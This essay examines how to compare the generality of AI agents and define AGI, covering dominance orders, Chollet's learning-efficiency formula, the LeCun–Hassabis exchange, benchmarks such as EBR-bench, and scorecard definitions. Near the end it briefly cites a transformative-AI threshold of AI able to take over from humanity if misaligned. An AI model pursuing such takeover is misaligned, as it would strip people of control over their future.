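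The same holds for any number of scales. If A's level is at least as high as B's on every scale, A can do every task B can. If B's level is higher on even one scale, B can do a task that demands B's level on that scale and nothing on the others, but A can't. So if the pool includes such tasks, A is at least as general as B exactly when A's level is at least as high as B's on every scale. This is dominance again, applied to ability levels instead of task scores.

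Comparing agents on 18 scales is still much simpler than comparing them on thousands of separate tasks. If two agents' levels on all the scales were independent, the chance of either dominating the other would be only 1 in 131,072. But under the assumptions behind the earlier table of leads, an agent whose average lead is twice its standard deviation dominates about 66% of the time on 18 scales, and almost never on a thousand separate tasks.

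The simplification works only if agents' abilities follow a few scales. Giving every task its own scale always reproduces the inclusion order, but it simplifies nothing. If there is an agent for every possible combination of n tasks, fewer than n scales cannot reproduce the order. The success of ADeLe's predictions suggests that language models are far from that extreme, but scales that predict correctly 80% of the time could still miss many strengths and weaknesses. The gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups may reflect one that the scales miss, since people take for granted that they will remember their own reasoning from one move to the next.

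Someone also has to choose the scales. ADeLe Team reports that the initial choice of categories matters little as long as the resulting models predict well. But two sets of scales could predict about equally well and still rank different pairs of agents. If we merge reasoning and knowledge into one scale by averaging the levels, the model in the example ranks above the person by 3.5 to 3, but if we keep the scales separate, neither ranks above the other.

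## Is generality about what an agent can do, or what it can learn to do?

The comparisons so far use what an agent can do when tested. But employers often hire people who can't do the job yet and expect them to learn it. Many researchers think "general" should mean this ability to learn.

To compare agents by what they can learn, we need a learning budget r, such as a number of days of practice. The learnable task set L(A, r) is the set of tasks on which agent A reaches the pass mark after using at most r to learn that task. With no budget, L(A, 0) is the task set S(A). A larger budget never removes a task, because A can stop practising early. A starts afresh for each task, so L(A, 30) may contain a hundred tasks even if A could not learn all of them in a single thirty-day period.

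### The order can change with the budget

Suppose a fixed program and two people, Dina and Emil, need these numbers of days to learn four jobs:

| | Keep accounts | Translate letters | Repair bicycles | Ice wedding cakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0 | 0 | never | never |
| Dina | 5 | 5 | 5 | never |
| Emil | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 |

On the first day, the program can do two jobs and the two people can do none, so it ranks strictly above both. After ten days, Dina can do both of the program's jobs and also repair bicycles, so she ranks first. After fifteen days, Emil can only ice cakes, so neither he nor Dina ranks above the other. After twenty days, he can do all four jobs and ranks above everyone.

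A is at least as general as B at every practice budget exactly when, on every task, A needs no more practice than B. This is dominance with learning times in place of scores, and the earlier argument about pass marks proves the equivalence. Comparing agents by what they can learn therefore still leaves some pairs of agents incomparable, and it requires us to choose a budget as well as a pool of tasks.

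We also have to choose what to count in the budget. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its interactive games, it counts moves as a measure of how much experience a player needed. With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline on average. But that run cost $17,332, enough to pay members of the public for about 1,350 attempts at a game, before bonuses. Whether Astra learns efficiently therefore depends on whether we count moves or money.

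### Chollet's definition

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* gives the best-known definition of intelligence as learning. Its starting point is that developers can buy skill at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone doesn't show intelligence. Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

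I = average over tasks in the scope of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E)]

- The scope is the set of tasks considered.
- θ is the pass mark for a task, and ω is the value someone places on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback the system meets in training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system up to the pass mark, so a system that often fails to learn scores less.
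- P stands for priors, the share of the information in the task's shortest solution that the system has at the start.
- E stands for experience, the relevant information that training supplies, as a share of the same solution. Information the system has already absorbed doesn't count again.
- G is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution still missing when we have both the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

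Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. One system starts with 200 of those bits and gains 300 from training, and the generalization difficulty is 0.4. Its fraction is 0.4/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8. A second system starts with 600 bits and gains 200. Its generalization difficulty is only 0.2 because it started with more information, so its fraction is 0.2/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.25. If both always reach the pass mark, the first gets more than three times as much credit for the same skill.

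The formula gives almost no credit for a task the system could already do, because the generalization difficulty is then close to zero. A system that began with every skill in the scope would score about zero, even though it would rank at least as high as any other by inclusion at every learning budget. Chollet accepts this because he attributes skill to the program a system produces and intelligence to the system itself. The formula therefore measures how efficiently a system learns, which is only part of what people mean by a general agent. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, similarly doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it.

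Using the formula also requires choosing a scope of tasks. Chollet says the value of one scope over another is entirely subjective, and he recommends tasks relevant to people. The values ω also weight the tasks, so if each of two systems learns some task more efficiently than the other, ω determines which system scores higher.

Chollet's rule for fair comparisons narrows the scope further, to tasks that every system compared can learn. A comparison of Dina and Emil would leave out wedding cakes, the one job that only Emil can learn. The rule makes sense for comparing speeds, but it removes some of the tasks that make agents incomparable.

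### LeCun and Hassabis

Chollet recommends a human scope partly because human abilities are specialised. People are good at finding a short route between a few points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest one. They handle shapes easily in two dimensions, less easily in three, and hardly at all in four. In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued publicly about whether intelligence specialised in this way should be called general.

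Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun thinks the term refers to human-level intelligence, which seems general only to us. LeCun's main example was chess, which people play badly because they lack the memory and speed to search many possible moves. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun adds that if people had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat them at chess. LeCun's objection is to the word "general", since LeCun doesn't doubt that machines will eventually match people in all domains.

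Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can run any program.

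Hassabis's claim concerns L(A, r) when r has no limit. If learning includes following instructions, a person with endless time and paper could carry out any program step by step, so the person's learnable set would contain every task that a program can do, leaving aside tasks with deadlines. But all universal learners are equally general by this standard. A laptop is as general as they are, because someone can install any program on it, and so probably would be the chip in LeCun's chess gadget if it had enough memory. The standard therefore can't explain why people seem more general than the gadget.

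The claim is too strong if an agent has to learn from examples alone. Legg proved that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

Universal learners with limited resources differ in what they can learn. Suppose a chess program takes a billion elementary steps to choose a move. A person working through them at one step per second, without sleeping, would need about 32 years per move. Beating a strong chess program by hand is therefore in the person's learnable set only if the budget and the time limits are absurdly generous. The gadget can't learn most of what people can, so at any realistic budget the two are incomparable, like Deep Blue and the ten-year-old.

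LeCun's chess example shows that people are not at the top of the order, but it doesn't show that they are no more general than a cat or a machine that can only play chess. In a direct reply to Hassabis, LeCun and three co-authors give another argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, limits on memory, time and attention restrict people to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true of every finite agent. If generality meant the share of all possible problems an agent can handle, every agent would score about zero, and the measure couldn't rank people below anything.

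Chollet's position lies between the two. He calls human intelligence general in the same limited sense that physical fitness is general. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna, yet fit people can also climb mountains, swim across lakes and play basketball. They would still die on the surface of Venus. Goldfeder and colleagues object that "general" in a limited sense is a contradiction in terms, but "general" need not mean "able to do everything", just as calling a person tall need not mean that nobody could be taller.

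Hassabis made a better argument than the one about Turing machines when he pointed out that brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. This concerns what people can learn with realistic resources, and it is good evidence that human learning extends far beyond the tasks that shaped it. However, no individual could design and build a 747 alone in a lifetime. The agent in that example is a very large team working over centuries, so we can infer little from its task set about what a single brain can do.

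### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI as its goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

They argue that a good definition has to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that most definitions of AGI fail at least one of these tests. Definitions that require an agent to do everything are not feasible with finite resources. Definitions based on human abilities are not consistent, because they call a specialised set of tasks general. Definitions based on what an agent can already do are hard to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing. They say a definition based on learning has a clear metric, which is how fast an agent adapts to new tasks.

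But speed of adaptation always depends on what is being learned. Dina learns three of the four jobs faster than Emil and never learns the fourth. To say who adapts faster overall, we would need to weight the jobs and decide how to score a job that an agent never learns. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined which tasks have utility, and call the choice largely orthogonal to their arguments. The choice may be irrelevant to their case for specialisation, but it can determine which of two agents counts as more adaptable.

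To check that a system could surpass people at any human task, testers would still have to try it on all of them or on a sample, and sampling requires a rule for choosing tasks. The definition also sets no time limit, so a system that needs a century per task would satisfy it. Measuring adaptation does let testers invent tasks after the developer has finished the system, which makes it harder to train for the test, but they still have to choose what kind of task to invent.

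SAI is more feasible than doing everything mainly because it doesn't require an agent to master the whole range of human tasks at once. A system that can learn any one of a thousand tasks in a week would need about nineteen years to learn them all in turn, and it might forget the early ones along the way. Someone who wants a single assistant for all thousand tasks needs to know whether a definition requires an agent to have mastered them all or only to be able to learn any one of them quickly.

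Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialized systems will keep outperforming general ones. Training a model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same capacity. They conclude that protein folding and laundry folding should be left to two different systems. But they accept that a combined system might match the specialists if it sends each task to a dedicated part of itself. Such a system would do everything either specialist can do, so it would rank at least as high as both in generality. Their argument is good advice for building capable systems, but one system can still be more general than another.

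### Do an agent's tools count?

An agent can also specialise by writing its own tools. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a setup where it could run code, and the model wrote new programs for each game. In a maze-like game with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added programs for combat, for predicting where the patrols would move, and for checking its predictions against what happened.

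ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its tests had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That is right for a comparison with those people, but Astra wrote the maze program itself. If every agent in a comparison can run code, that ability is part of the resource budget, and whatever an agent builds with it should count as the agent's own work. Chollet assigns credit in the same way in his framework. He treats an algorithm that trains a network to play a game as the intelligent system, and the trained network as its product.

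Ready-made tools, by contrast, can erase the differences between agents. If the budget includes a chess engine someone else wrote, every agent that can operate it can play superb chess, so the task no longer separates them. If the budget includes unrestricted calls to experts and other programs, any agent that reliably knows whom to ask can do almost everything that anyone can do. Such agents would nearly all tie, much as universal learners tie when they have unlimited time.

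An agent's task set also depends on whether it keeps its tools. If an agent has saved its maze program, it can solve similar mazes at once, so those mazes move from its learnable set into its task set. An agent that loses its programs after every game has to learn again each time.

### Do current models learn from practice?

In January 2026, Hassabis said that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs" and named gaps in how current systems learn (Fortune, 2026). In May, The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, thought AI systems still couldn't learn from experience. Epoch AI tested this ability with EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game. The game has to be obscure because a model trained on its strategies wouldn't need to learn them by playing.

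Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) describes the first results. Models played the game 10 or 30 times with the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could take notes. Only the last fifth of their playthroughs counted, so they could use the rest to experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert who had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

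The models made basic mistakes. Fatigue removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and random play took 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. The models also tried few decks, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so poor notes weren't their only problem. A later, more detailed guide had a larger effect.

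Newer models did score higher than older ones, but they started out better rather than gaining more from practice. Whether this counts as learning depends on what we count as the agent. A released model that doesn't improve with practice has a learnable set no larger than its task set, at least for this game. But a company that retrains its models might well teach the next one to play. If the agent is the company together with its training methods, its learnable set is larger.

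Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a learning score that compares a model's best result in the last two of ten playthroughs with its best result when it gets only two playthroughs. At the time of an outside audit in July, these scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. But by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

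GPT-6 Astra improved on earlier results in a different way. It reached a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting a single card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports. The card lets a player avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel, and the best human player had used it too. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning, not whether a model could find "one weird trick". But finding the trick was also a very effective kind of learning, so the ban changed the task to suit Epoch AI's idea of what learning should involve.

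Epoch AI also recruited 15 people to play the game for comparison and allowed each up to 60 hours. Thirteen stayed long enough to count, and the best player achieved all 21 objectives. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best. Comparing how much people and models learn is harder. Epoch AI measures a person's progress from their first two playthroughs, which they knew wouldn't count, but it tells the models in the two-playthrough test to score as high as possible immediately. This may make people look like better learners than they are. The test may also underestimate the models, since the auditors found that the models could learn only through their notes and summaries of earlier play.

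A learning score measures how much an agent improves with practice, so it doesn't show which agent can learn the larger set of tasks. A model that improves from 14 objectives to 16 gains less than one that improves from 5 to 10, but it plays better both before and after practice. To compare what the two models can learn, we need their scores at each budget, not just their gains.

Two other benchmarks test models over longer periods. *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks in areas like software engineering, scientific discovery and formal mathematics, and an agent works on each for at least 12 hours. Learning speed on these tasks roughly doubled every three months across generations of models. Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam* describes a test on open-ended problems in machine learning research, where which models do better depends on how long they work. A laboratory that has a day for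 such a problem may therefore need a different model from one that has a week.

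## What do definitions of AGI do with uneven profiles?

None of the comparisons so far ranks every pair of agents unless someone chooses weights, scales or a budget. But a definition of AGI only has to separate agents that count as AGI from those that don't, so it can leave pairs within each group unranked.

The boundary has to respect the partial order, so if an agent counts as AGI, any other agent that can do everything it can should count as well. For a finite pool of tasks, a definition that meets this condition is equivalent to a list of minimum task sets, and an agent qualifies if it can do everything in at least one of them. With twenty tasks, a definition that requires all twenty has one set on its list. A definition that requires any eleven has 167,960 sets, none of which contains another, so there are many very different ways to barely qualify.

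Most published definitions of AGI set one of four requirements. An agent must match people at everything, manage a certain share of tasks, reach a certain total score, or reach a certain score on a measure that penalises uneven profiles. The same four options exist for definitions based on learning, but they apply to the tasks an agent can learn rather than the tasks it can already do.

### Matching people at everything

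Demis Hassabis, quoted by Helen Toner, defines AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit. To meet this definition, an agent has to weakly dominate a human profile, matching or exceeding it on every task, so the tasks don't need to be weighted. But a single weakness, however small, disqualifies the agent.

A model can outperform another on almost every benchmark and still fall slightly short of its profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reproduces Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 17 benchmarks. Gemini scored higher on 16 of them. On the remaining one, a software engineering test, Gemini scored 76.2% and GPT-5.1 scored 76.3%. If GPT-5.1's profile were the standard, Gemini would miss it by 0.1 percentage points on that one test.

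People disagree about whether this strictness is a fault. In February 2026, *AGI is Here*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the latest models "minimum viable AGI". One commenter replied that if a typical person can do a computer task that a system can't, the system is "unambiguously narrow". Another expected that a few such tasks would always remain but wouldn't seem very important, so people would be tempted to call the system AGI anyway. The first commenter's rule uses "narrow" very broadly, since it puts a system that can't do just one such task in the same class as Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

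The rule also needs a human profile to match. One candidate is the median adult score on each task, though this profile might not match any real person. If ten abilities were independent, only about one person in a thousand would reach the median on all ten. People's abilities are positively correlated, so the true share is higher, but most adults would still fall short on at least one. For specialised work, however, the standard is very low, because the median adult can't read Finnish or design a bridge. As Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?*, beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists for most jobs.

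A stricter standard compares the system with the best human at each task. Todd gives the example of "TED-AI" (top-human-expert-dominating AI), the forecasting group AI Futures' term for a system at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. No single person could meet this standard, since nobody is the best at both surgery and contract law.

All humans together, if well coordinated, set an even stricter standard, because large groups can do things that no expert can do alone, such as designing an airliner. An agent that meets this standard also matches the best experts, and one that matches the best experts also matches the typical adult. People who choose different standards may therefore disagree about when AGI arrives, but not about which standard a system would meet first. Each standard also depends on the resource budget. A reader of Todd's essay points out that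 an expert can do far more mathematics with pencil and paper than without them, and even more with mathematical software.

### Managing a share of tasks

OpenAI's definition requires AGI to do "most economically valuable work", not all of it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, requires a higher share of tasks. Todd quotes him as defining AGI as AI that is at least as good as people at "nearly all" of the cognitive things they do.

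A definition of this kind sets how well an agent must do a task and how many tasks it must do that well. *AGI is Here* requires only that a system can "meaningfully attempt" most human tasks, which is a very low pass mark. The 2023 DeepMind proposal, "Levels of AGI", states its pass marks as percentiles of skilled adults. A general system is "competent" at the 50th percentile, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The skilled adults are different people for different tasks, so this is again a composite profile. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary, the best systems of 2024 were only "emerging", which is the level below "competent" and corresponds to an unskilled person. Todd reports the same result from a 2025 update.

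Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scale instead has levels for the number of tasks. The pass mark is "mastery", but they don't specify what counts as mastery. They rated four systems on this scale.

| Level | What the agent can do | Systems rated |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
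| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | none |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | none |

Level G.4 requires a share of tasks and G.5 requires a complete match, so the scale uses a different kind of boundary for its last step. It also ranks ChatGPT-3.5 above Waymo's car, although each can do things the other can't. This ranking results from how the scale counts domains, with translation and giving advice as separate domains but all of driving as one.

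A definition of AGI that requires a system to do "most" human work allows gaps but doesn't restrict where they are. Two systems that can each do 60% of human work would both qualify, even though the tasks they can both do may make up only 20% of it. A company that switched from one to the other might lose most of the capabilities it had bought.

If the shares depend on what people pay for the work, a system can also fall back below the boundary because it is successful. Suppose a system can do work that accounts for 55% of all pay, and competition from cheap copies of the system halves the price of that work. If other pay stays the same, the work's share of the total falls to 38%, so the system no longer does most economically valuable work, even though it has lost no ability. A definition can avoid this by fixing prices at a particular date, but OpenAI's doesn't specify one.

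### Adding up a score

The best-known scorecard is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It defines AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies nearly all major human IQ tests. Each ability has its own set of tests. A score of 100% means human-level proficiency, and the overall score is the average of the ten ability scores.

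The table shows the results for two OpenAI models, recalculated from the individual test results that Fourati reproduces.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% | 40% |
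| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| Average | 27% | 57% |

Fourati gives GPT-5's overall score as 58%, while Todd gives 57%. Todd expected the later GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory if it had the right tools, but doubted it would reach 100% on every ability. Todd also suspected that even a perfect score wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities would be hard to test.

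No ability can score more than 100%, so the average reaches 100% only if every ability does. A threshold of 100% therefore requires a system to match people at every ability, whatever the weights. The weights matter for any lower threshold, and for claims about how close a system is to AGI.

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it ranks at least as high under any weights. But its score could be anything from 0%, with all the weight on storing memories, to 100%, with all the weight on mathematics. Even counting the two long-term memory abilities as one would raise its score from 57% to 61%, so someone who set the threshold for AGI at 60% would call GPT-5 AGI only if they counted them as one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to composite scores, that an equally plausible model could give a very different number, is therefore stronger against a threshold than against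 a ranking.

The ability scores are themselves averages of uneven results. Speed, for example, combines ten tests. GPT-5 gets full marks on three, for reading, writing and working with numbers, and zero on the other seven, which include reaction times. Its speed score is therefore 30%, which doesn't match its performance on any of the tests.

### Penalising imbalance

Fourati objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for complete failure in another. The proposed remedy uses the generalized mean. For n scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, this is

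((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering p gives the low scores more influence. For scores of 90 and 10, the result is 50 at p = 1, 30 at p = 0 (where the geometric mean replaces the formula), and 18 at p = −1. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score, 10. Two scores of 50 give 50 for every value of p.

Fourati averages the results over all exponents from −1 to 1 instead of choosing a single one. For both models, this "coherence" score is much lower than the ordinary average.

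| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The coherence score never falls when an agent improves at one ability and gets worse at none, so it respects dominance, unlike measures that reward evenness alone. It can also rank the all-rounder from the earlier example above both specialists, which no weighted total can do.

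However, GPT-5's result depends heavily on how the formula treats its score of zero for storing memories. With p at or below 0, a single zero would make the result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of a full score. If the replacement were 1% of a full score, GPT-5's coherence score would be about 36% instead of 24%. No short test could distinguish an ability of 1% from an ability of a millionth. Fourati also imagines a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for storing memories. Its ordinary average would be three percentage points higher, but its coherence score would be about 55%, more than twice GPT-5's.

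The reason for the penalty is that abilities depend on one another, so the weakest can limit what the whole system achieves. This is convincing for work that needs several abilities at once. For example, an assistant that forgets its clients can't manage their accounts, however good its arithmetic. But if the task pool included managing accounts, the assistant would fail that task and its score would fall without a penalty. The penalty is a substitute for tasks that separate ability tests leave out, and the ability scores alone aren't enough to work out how large it should be.

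Fourati offers some support for the coherence score from a separate test. Two versions of GPT-5 got about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and these results are closer to the model's coherence score of 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the score on any one test depends on how hard its designers made it.

### Four verdicts on one assistant

Suppose an office assistant has the scores out of 100 shown in the first column of this table. The last column shows each ability's share of all office work.

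| | Assistant | Typical adult | Best expert | Share of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | 96 | 40 | 90 | 20% |
| Mathematics | 98 | 20 | 95 | 10% |
| Writing reports | 80 | 50 | 95 | 30% |
| Planning projects | 45 | 50 | 90 | 25% |
| Remembering last week's work | 6 | 60 | 80 | 15% |

To compute the two scores, we divide the assistant's result on each ability by the typical adult's and cap the ratio at 100%. The five ratios are 100%, 100%, 100%, 90% and 10%. Suppose a system needs at least 75% on either score to count as AGI.

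| Definition | Result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Match the typical adult at everything | Falls short on planning and memory | No |
| Outperform the typical adult at most work | Better at 60% of the work | Yes |
| Total score of at least 75% | 80% | Yes |
| Coherence score of at least 75% | 60% | No |

If we compare the assistant with the best experts instead, it isn't an AGI under any of the four definitions. It outperforms them at only 30% of the work, and its total score falls to 68%, which the coherence score can't exceed. The result also depends on the boundary. With the typical adult as the standard, the assistant passes on both scores if the boundary is 50% and fails on both if it is 90%. So people who know every number in the table could still disagree about whether the assistant is an AGI.

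### Has AGI arrived?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues published in Nature in February 2026, argues that it does. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. This definition bases the boundary on a share of tasks, and they don't try to make it exact. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that there is "no 'bright line' test", although some cases are clear, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

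Their evidence comes in three tiers, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for their university. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They think leading language models have reached the first two. They also argue that general intelligence can't require mastery of everything, because no individual has mastered everything.

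This argument works against anyone who demands that a machine match the best experts at everything. It is less effective against Todd, who says that current systems are worse than almost all people at some tasks, such as managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, finding one's way around visually, dealing with people who are trying to cheat, and learning from experience over more than about a week. A person's gaps are typically in specialised work that most other people can't do either, while the models' gaps were in things that nearly everyone can do. Two profiles can have equally many gaps and still be incomparable, so the fact that people have gaps too doesn't show that a model's gaps are unimportant.

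Some critics argue that the comment's standard shifts during the argument. The philosopher Daniel Story, writing on Daily Nous, notes that its definition refers to human cognitive tasks, yet it later dismisses tasks involving movement as a sign of bias towards humans. The objection is fair. Leaving out movement may be reasonable, but the conclusion then applies only to a smaller pool of tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because a system can have fairly general abilities without reaching the level that a particular definition of AGI requires.

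Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that benchmarks are poor evidence of this competence because developers train models to do well on them. In one study they cite, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. This is a reason to compare agents on more kinds of task, including ones where the right response is to admit uncertainty, rather than to stop comparing them by what they can do.

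Other critics do reject that comparison. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, points out that a large enough look-up table could store a good reply to every possible message without being intelligent at all. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the Nature comment to functionalism, a theory that identifies minds by what they do. *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to Nature, argues that statistical prediction already explains what language models do, so we don't need to attribute intelligence to them.

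No boundary based on profiles could satisfy these critics, because Maudlin's table could do the same tasks as a person among those that consist of exchanging messages. They object to the word "intelligence". They could accept that a system is general, in the sense that it can do a wide range of tasks, and still deny that it is intelligent.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discount mathematical proofs by AI. Models had solved some of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the researchers reply that such problems may have stayed open because few people had worked on them. This objection would not apply to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, because many people have worked on it.

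On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The agent that proved the hypothesis was therefore a team, although Claude did much of the work.

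On this task, the team did better than every mathematician who had tried in 167 years, but the proof barely changes a system's rating under any of the four kinds of definition. A system that lacks one ability of the typical adult still doesn't match the typical adult's profile. If a system is judged by its share of tasks, the proof adds only one task. GPT-5 already scored 100% for mathematics on the scorecard in 2025, so also proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise a model's score, whether we use the ordinary average or the coherence score.

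The proof strengthens Chen and colleagues' case because it is an example of their third tier. It also counters the suggestion that AI solves only obscure problems. But it doesn't undermine the broader point that success at one task is poor evidence of success at others. Epoch AI's study of real work, in which no model met the standard on any task, still supports that point.

### Vagueness and incomparability

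Toner thinks uneven abilities have made the term AGI unhelpful, because a system can meet some definitions years before others. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, a system with a human profile would have met most definitions at about the same time. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people declared that AGI had arrived, while others thought it was at least a decade away. Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud that people could point at from far away without agreeing on the details, but current AI is inside it.

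In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the same image to defend the term. He describes hikers climbing towards a cloud on a mountain. The mist thickens gradually, so they can't say when they entered the cloud, but at some point they are clearly inside it, and later they are clearly above it. The word "cloud" is still useful, because hikers who know there is a cloud ahead can bring ropes for the poor visibility. The word is least useful near the edge, and Ord considers it already debatable whether AI has reached that point.

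Ord is right that a term can be useful without a sharp boundary. Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, can consistently claim that AGI has arrived and that we'll never know exactly when. But a cloud on a mountain differs from AGI in that altitude is a total order, so hikers can always tell which of them is higher. The cloud is vague because they have no agreed altitude at which it begins, and anyone can remove that vagueness by choosing a threshold, such as visibility below 50 metres.

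When two agents can each do tasks the other can't, there is no single level of generality to measure. In the office assistant example, the four definitions gave different verdicts because each combined the scores differently, even though every score, weight and boundary was exact. Sharper boundaries would make each verdict more precise but wouldn't show which definition to use.

An AI system that keeps improving will eventually be clearly past a vague threshold, but improvement in one ability doesn't settle incomparability. Even if a system becomes good enough at mathematics to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it won't match a person who can remember last week's work until it can do that too.

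Toner proposes replacing AGI with specific milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. This helps mainly with incomparability, because each milestone specifies which abilities matter. The milestones can still be vague. For example, people may disagree about whether research is fully automated if a person approves the budget.

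Ord prefers a threshold based on effects. AI would count as transformative when, for example, it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, had made half of all people permanently unemployable, or had doubled the global rate of technological progress. In the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one reply grants that such conditions "are vague and could come apart from each other". Vagueness remains a problem, because it is hard to say when someone is permanently unemployable. But the threshold is still consistent if an AI meets some conditions and not others, because any one of them is enough. Nobody has to decide whether an AI that meets one condition is more advanced than an AI that meets another.
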